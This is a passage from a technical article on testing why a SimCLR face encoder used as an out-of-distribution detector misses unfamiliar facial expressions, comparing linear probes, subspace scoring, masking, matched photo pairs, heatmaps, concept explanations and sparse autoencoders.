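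They also cropped the eyes and mouth from each face, passed the crops through a small network trained on ImageNet, and trained a linear probe on the features. The probe reached 51.1%, almost as high as the SimCLR encoder, although the network had no special training on faces. This confirms that the eyes and mouth contain much of the information about expression. It also suggests that SimCLR training on faces added little beyond what a general image network provides.

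Liu and colleagues ran the closest test to the one needed for the failed detector, using a frozen encoder, a linear probe and the same dataset. A hand-designed summary of each image's edge directions, which used no trained network, reached 45.5%, only four points below SimCLR. Fully supervised networks reached 67.6% and 69.9%.

These results make it unlikely that contrastive face encoders in general are completely insensitive to expression, but the encoder in the detector study could be an exception. It learned from still photographs, whereas both groups trained on video, where the same person appears in many frames and expression may help tell the frames apart.

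Shu and colleagues argue that identity and hairstyle act as shortcuts in contrastive training. To make identity less useful, they added frames of the same person, taken at least three seconds apart, to the images that training pushes apart. With the encoder frozen, accuracy rose from 54.1% to 55.5%. Expression accuracy after retraining fell from 57.7% to 55.5% when they extended SimCLR training from 50 to 150 epochs, and they suspect that the encoder was learning identity instead. But face recognition accuracy stayed almost the same over that period (61.6% and 61.4%), which gives their explanation little support.

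A network that learns to identify people can still retain information about their expressions. Schwartz, O'Nell and colleagues (2023), in *Challenging the Classical View*, trained networks to identify people, froze the weights and trained a linear readout for expression. The readout could label expressions in a new set of faces, while readouts from untrained networks stayed close to chance. In later layers, the features that distinguish people and those that distinguish expressions became closer to perpendicular. An encoder can therefore use most of its embedding for identity and still keep expression in a few separate directions, where it would have little effect on a distance score.

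### Scoring in the probe's subspace

A probe can find information that the detector never uses. To check whether the score is at fault, the user can keep only the directions the probe relies on and compute the OOD score again. A probe for seven expressions has seven weight vectors, but only the differences between them affect its choice, so they define at most six directions. With perpendicular unit vectors for those directions as the columns of a matrix B, the new score is

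$$u = B^\top e, \qquad s_B = (u-m)^\top S^{-1}(u-m)$$

Here m and S are the mean and covariance of the familiar training images after the same projection.

In the earlier dilution example, noisy coordinates hid a perfect feature and left the AUROC at 53.5%. If the probe's six directions are that feature and five noisy coordinates, the AUROC rises to about 96%. The encoder hasn't changed, so a rise like that would show that the fault is in the score. If the embedding contained no information about expression, the AUROC would stay near 50%.

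Random six-dimensional subspaces are needed as a control to check whether using fewer dimensions helps by itself, and a probe trained on shuffled labels is needed to check whether the fitting procedure creates an apparent gain. The AUROC must also be computed on images that were not used to fit the probe.

A probe trained on the unfamiliar expressions has information that no real detector would have, so its AUROC is useful for diagnosis but not a fair estimate of performance. Training a second probe on the familiar expressions alone shows whether their labels are enough to find the right directions.

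The test can also miss usable information. Suppose familiar faces lie at −1 and +1 along one direction and unfamiliar faces lie at 0. Distance from the overall mean gives every unfamiliar face a lower score than any familiar face, so the AUROC is 0% even though the groups are perfectly separate. An AUROC far below 50% therefore also indicates usable information, and distance to the nearest familiar class would be a better score.

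If the probe fails on the detector's input, the user should repeat it at earlier layers. If it succeeds at one of them, a later layer removed or scrambled the feature. For a SimCLR detector, the first comparison should be between the encoder's output and the projection head's.

### Covering the mouth and eyebrows

Masking tests whether a region affects the score. The user covers the mouth and eyebrows, recomputes the OOD score, then repeats this with masks of equal area elsewhere on the face. The change in each image's score is more informative here than the change in AUROC, because a detector already at chance has almost no accuracy to lose.

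Because masking alone can raise the score, only the difference from the control masks counts, and even that shows only that something at the mouth matters, perhaps a moustache. To isolate expression, the user can compare familiar and unfamiliar faces, as in this invented example:

| Average rise in OOD score | Mouth covered | Control area covered | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar expressions | 48 | 30 | 18 |
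| Unfamiliar expressions | 40 | 30 | 10 |

Covering the mouth raises both scores, but it raises the unfamiliar faces' scores by 8 less. This is expected if the unfamiliar expression had been adding 8 to the score before the mask hid it. If the embedding contained nothing about expression, the two increases should be about equal.

The mouth has stronger edges than a cheek, so covering it removes more detail than covering an equal area of cheek. Control masks should therefore include other detailed regions, such as the hairline, and the test should try several ways of filling the masked area. FER-2013 photographs are only 48 pixels wide, so an eyebrow is just a few pixels high and a slightly misplaced mask may cover the wrong feature.

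Training the encoder on masked faces would make the masks less unfamiliar. Shu and colleagues included covered eyes and mouths among their image alterations. But contrastive training rewards an encoder for matching a masked copy with an unmasked one, so the encoder may learn to rely less on the region being tested.

Changing the facial expression avoids the need for a mask. *Convolutional neural networks reveal differences in action units of facial expressions* describes faces in which researchers varied one muscle movement at a time. Pulling up the corners of the lips strengthened the "happy" response of networks trained on either of two face databases, and larger movements strengthened it more. Stretching the mouth open weakened the response, especially in networks trained on one of the databases. Those networks were supervised classifiers, but the same images could test whether an OOD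 score responds to a smile. Edited faces can look artificial too, so a control should change something unrelated to expression by a similar amount.

### One person with two expressions

A matched pair shows the same person with two different expressions. The Karolinska Directed Emotional Faces, which Schwartz and colleagues used, are well suited to this. The set shows 70 people, each with seven expressions from five angles, and includes two photographs of every combination. The distance between the embeddings of those two photographs serves as a control, because neither the person nor the expression changes.

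If the encoder does not capture facial expression, its embeddings of a smiling and a frowning photograph of one person should be no further apart than those of two smiling photographs of that person. To test the detector, the user can take pairs of photographs, one with a familiar expression and one with an unfamiliar expression, and count how often the unfamiliar one gets the higher out-of-distribution score. A detector with no information about expression would score the unfamiliar one higher in about half the pairs.

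Pairs are especially good at revealing dilution, because much of the noise in a score comes from differences between people. In the example with 2,048 coordinates, let ρ be the correlation between each noisy coordinate's values in the two photographs of a pair. The share of pairs that the detector ranks correctly is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{8}{90.5\sqrt{1-\rho^2}}\right)$$

With unrelated people, ρ is 0 and the share equals the ordinary AUROC, 53.5%. It rises to 61% at ρ = 0.95 and to 73% at ρ = 0.99. These figures extend the earlier illustration and are not measurements. With only one pair from each of 70 people, the standard error is about six points, so a result of 61% could easily be due to chance.

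Pose has to stay constant as well as the person. Liu and colleagues point out that people tend to lower their heads when they are sad, so an encoder could separate a sad photograph from a neutral one by pose. Studio photographs also differ from the pictures in FER-2013. Schwartz and colleagues converted them to greyscale, cropped them and shrank them to 48 pixels to match their networks' training images, but posed expressions may still be clearer than everyday ones.

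### The same heatmap from a supervised encoder

The heatmap is more useful when compared with maps of the same faces from the supervised classifier, made with the same layer and target. The OOD distance is a suitable target because it can be computed from either network's embedding. An untrained encoder should again serve as a control. For each map, the user measures the share of positive and negative values within boxes around the mouth and eyebrows, then compares the networks' averages over many randomly chosen faces.

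This test needs a finer grid than 2×2, and probably new encoders trained on larger images. The networks' training should also match as closely as possible. Yang and colleagues trained their classifier for 150 epochs and their SimCLR encoder for 500, so a difference between the two networks' maps might not come from the labels.

Even a clear difference would be weak evidence about what the embedding contains. Shu and colleagues made Grad-CAM maps of their encoders and describe the SimCLR maps as mostly falling on areas irrelevant to emotion. This is almost the same observation as in the detector study, yet the frozen SimCLR encoder reached 53.5% accuracy in classifying eight expressions. With all their changes to training, the maps moved towards the eyes and mouth, but frozen accuracy rose only to 56.4%. The comparison is rough because the maps come from selected faces and the paper doesn't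 specify their target, but it would still have been wrong to infer from the SimCLR maps that the embedding contained no information about expression.

### The predictions side by side

The table assumes that every test has its controls. "Supervised limit" means the best result that a comparable network trained with labels achieves.

| Test | Missing from the embedding | Diluted in the score | Removed before the layer used | Overlap in the images |
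|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | no better than an untrained encoder at any layer | clearly better than an untrained encoder | better only at an earlier layer | better, but soon reaches a low supervised limit |
| Score in the probe's subspace | AUROC near 50% | AUROC rises sharply | rises only at an earlier layer | rises no further than the supervised limit |
| Mouth mask against control masks | same difference for familiar and unfamiliar faces | slightly different | same at the layer used | same for lookalikes |
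| One person, two expressions | unfamiliar face scores higher in half of pairs | in more than half | in half, but more at an earlier layer | in half of lookalike pairs, even with labels |
| Heatmap of a supervised encoder | may differ at the mouth | may differ at the mouth | may differ at the mouth | probably similar |

The first two tests separate the explanations best, and the heatmaps separate them least. If the probe succeeds and the subspace score rises, dilution is the natural conclusion, whatever the heatmap looks like. If the probe fails at every layer, the encoder probably needs different training, but this should be checked with a more flexible readout, since the information may be present in a form that a linear probe can't use.

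Diagnosing overlap requires an outside measure of how hard the task is. Schwartz and colleagues cite a human accuracy of 65% on FER-2013, and their supervised network reached 63.5%. A probe accuracy of 50% therefore looks better against a realistic limit of 65% to 70% than against 100%. Some of the shortfall may come from labels on which people disagree, and changing the encoder or the score would not recover that part.

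More than one explanation may be true. An encoder could learn expression weakly, and the score could then dilute what it learned. The probe would then beat the untrained encoder by a few points, and the subspace score would improve only modestly. This mixed result seems the most likely one for the face detector, given how little SimCLR gained over edge directions in the study by Liu and colleagues.

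### A detector that draws its own heatmap

Some methods build the explanation into the detector. Hornauer and Belagiannis (2022), in *Heatmap-based Out-of-Distribution Detection*, start with a trained classifier and leave its weights alone. They then train a second network, a decoder, to turn the classifier's features and predicted class into an image-sized map. For ID images, the decoder should produce zeros everywhere. For an OOD training image x, it should produce the difference from x*, the nearest ID image of the predicted class in the feature space:

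$$H = \mathrm{norm}(x^*) - \mathrm{norm}(x)$$

The norm operation rescales pixel values to between −1 and 1. The OOD score is the largest absolute value across the colour channels at each pixel, averaged over the image.

Unlike a Grad-CAM map, this heatmap determines the detector's decision. The decision depends on the map's absolute brightness, and a blank map means the detector classifies the image as in-distribution. Hornauer and Belagiannis report that the method mostly outperformed earlier detectors for fixed classifiers trained on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

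However, the map would be little help with the missed faces. A missed image has a low score by definition, so its map would be almost blank and would confirm the miss without explaining it. The target map is also the difference between two pictures, so it includes differences in hair, lighting and background as well as expression. The method needs a classifier with labels and a collection of OOD training images. Hornauer and Belagiannis used 80 Million Tiny Images in their CIFAR experiments, but such a varied collection would probably not teach the decoder to notice an unfamiliar expression. Since the method creates a new detector, it can't explain a failure of SSD or a nearest-neighbour score.

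### Explanations in terms of concepts

Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations for Out-Of-Distribution Detectors*, replace regions with concepts, which are properties a person can recognise. They compare images that a classifier gives the same label. In their example, ID images labelled "Dolphin" should have similar patterns of concept scores, so an OOD image with that label may stand out because its pattern differs. Their framework is meant to work with many detectors, treating each as a black box, and they illustrate it with one that uses an energy score computed from a classifier's outputs.

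An unusually low concept score shows that an image lacks something typical of its class, which a Grad-CAM map doesn't capture. Concepts can also distinguish a smile from a moustache in the same place.

The explanation depends on the list of concepts. If none of them describes the unfamiliar expression, two faces may have matching patterns of concept scores even though the embedding distinguishes them. A difference in a concept's score also doesn't prove that the detector used that concept, so the user has to change the concept and see whether the OOD score changes. For an encoder without classes, the user would need another comparison group, such as the nearest training images.

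### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder looks for concepts without a prepared list. It is a small network that rewrites an activation vector a as a longer list z, in which only a few entries are active, and then rebuilds the original from it. A version that keeps the k largest entries can take the form

$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_1a+b_1), \qquad \hat a = W_2z+b_2$$

Training makes the rebuilt vector â close to a. Only k entries can be active at once, in the hope that each will represent a single concept. *Interpretable and Testable Vision Features via Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) applies sparse autoencoders to vision transformers such as CLIP and DINOv2. A user selects patches of an image, and the autoencoder helps find other images with similar features. The paper argues that explanations should be testable by experiment and allow precise changes to a model's behaviour.

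Two recent papers connect these features to OOD detection. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) applies a top-k autoencoder to a trained network's activations and considers both new classes and changes in the inputs' appearance. *Sparsity as a Key* (2026) rewrites a vision transformer's class token in this sparse form and detects OOD images by checking whether the usual structure of the active features is disrupted.

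A feature in the face encoder that activates for smiles would be better evidence that the encoder represents smiling than a bright mouth in a heatmap. The user could also set the feature to zero, rebuild the embedding and recompute the OOD score. If the score changed much more than it did after removing other features of similar size, the detector would be sensitive to that feature. This test needs no mask, but the altered embedding might be unlike any that a real image produces.

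Failing to find a smile feature would prove much less. In the dilution example, expression accounts for one of 2,048 equal shares of the variance, or about 0.05%, so an autoencoder could reconstruct the other 99.95% and leave expression out completely. People usually name a feature by looking at the images that activate it most, and a feature that seems to mean "smile" may respond to visible teeth. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), which studies vision autoencoders, cites a paper titled *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*. A diagnosis that depends on one feature should therefore hold up when the user retrains the autoencoder. Where labels exist, a linear probe is simpler and more sensitive than an autoencoder.

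### What to report beside a heatmap

Readers need six pieces of information to assess a heatmap or repeat it for another encoder. The examples in the table are for a hypothetical figure of missed facial expressions.

| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Target | SSD score computed from the encoder output h, with positive and negative values in different colours |
| Layer | output of the last residual block |
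| Grid size | 7×7 for a 224-pixel image, enlarged by bilinear interpolation |
| Normalisation | one colour scale for all images from the same model, with each map's largest raw value printed beside it |
| Image selection | 20 missed and 20 detected faces, chosen at random before making any maps |
| Comparison model | a supervised encoder and an untrained one, with the same target and layer |

If the target compares the image with other images, the paper should also identify those images. These details fit in a caption or a short appendix, and publishing the script that made the figure would resolve any remaining doubts. If a heatmap is only an illustration, the paper can say so and base its diagnosis on the probe.
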